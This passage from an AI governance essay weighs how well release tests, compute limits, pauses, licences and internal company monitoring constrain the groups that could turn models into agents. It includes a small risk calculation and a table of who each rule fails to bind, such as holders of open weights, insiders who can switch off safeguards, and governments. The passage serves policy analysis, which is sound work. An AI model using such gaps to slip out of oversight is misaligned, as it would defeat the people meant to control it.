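Whether it is enough to bind the lawful majority depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 groups could each convert a model, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking the rules in a given year. If the harm grows with the number of agents, as it might with lost jobs or careless payments, rules that 999 groups obey prevent nearly all of it. But the chance that at least one group breaks them is

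1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a single agent could help start an epidemic, these rules would leave people exposed in most years. To guard against that kind of danger, governments have to keep sufficiently capable models from existing, or at least from spreading, whether their makers call them tools or agents.

| Kind of rule | Works best against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developers that sell or publish models | People who already have the weights |
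| Limits on training and chips | Anyone who needs thousands of chips to train a new model | Small groups that convert or run an existing one |
| Pause set by breakout time | Frontier developers in countries that take part | People with open-weight models that are already public |
| Licences, liability and identification | Businesses with customers and assets to lose | Criminals and secret government projects |

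A developer's own managers are hard to place in this table, because they hold the weights and can switch off any safeguard. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls and monitoring on use inside the company as well, binding employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Outsiders would still need a way to verify that those controls work.

Governments are harder to bind, since they write the licensing rules and can exempt themselves. Only other governments can pressure them. Under the MIRI draft, a country must give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, and the other countries can use that year to make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. If they also want to stop it from deploying agents, they have to remove its strong tool models or most of the chips that run them, because it could convert any models it still had on the day the notice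 ran out.
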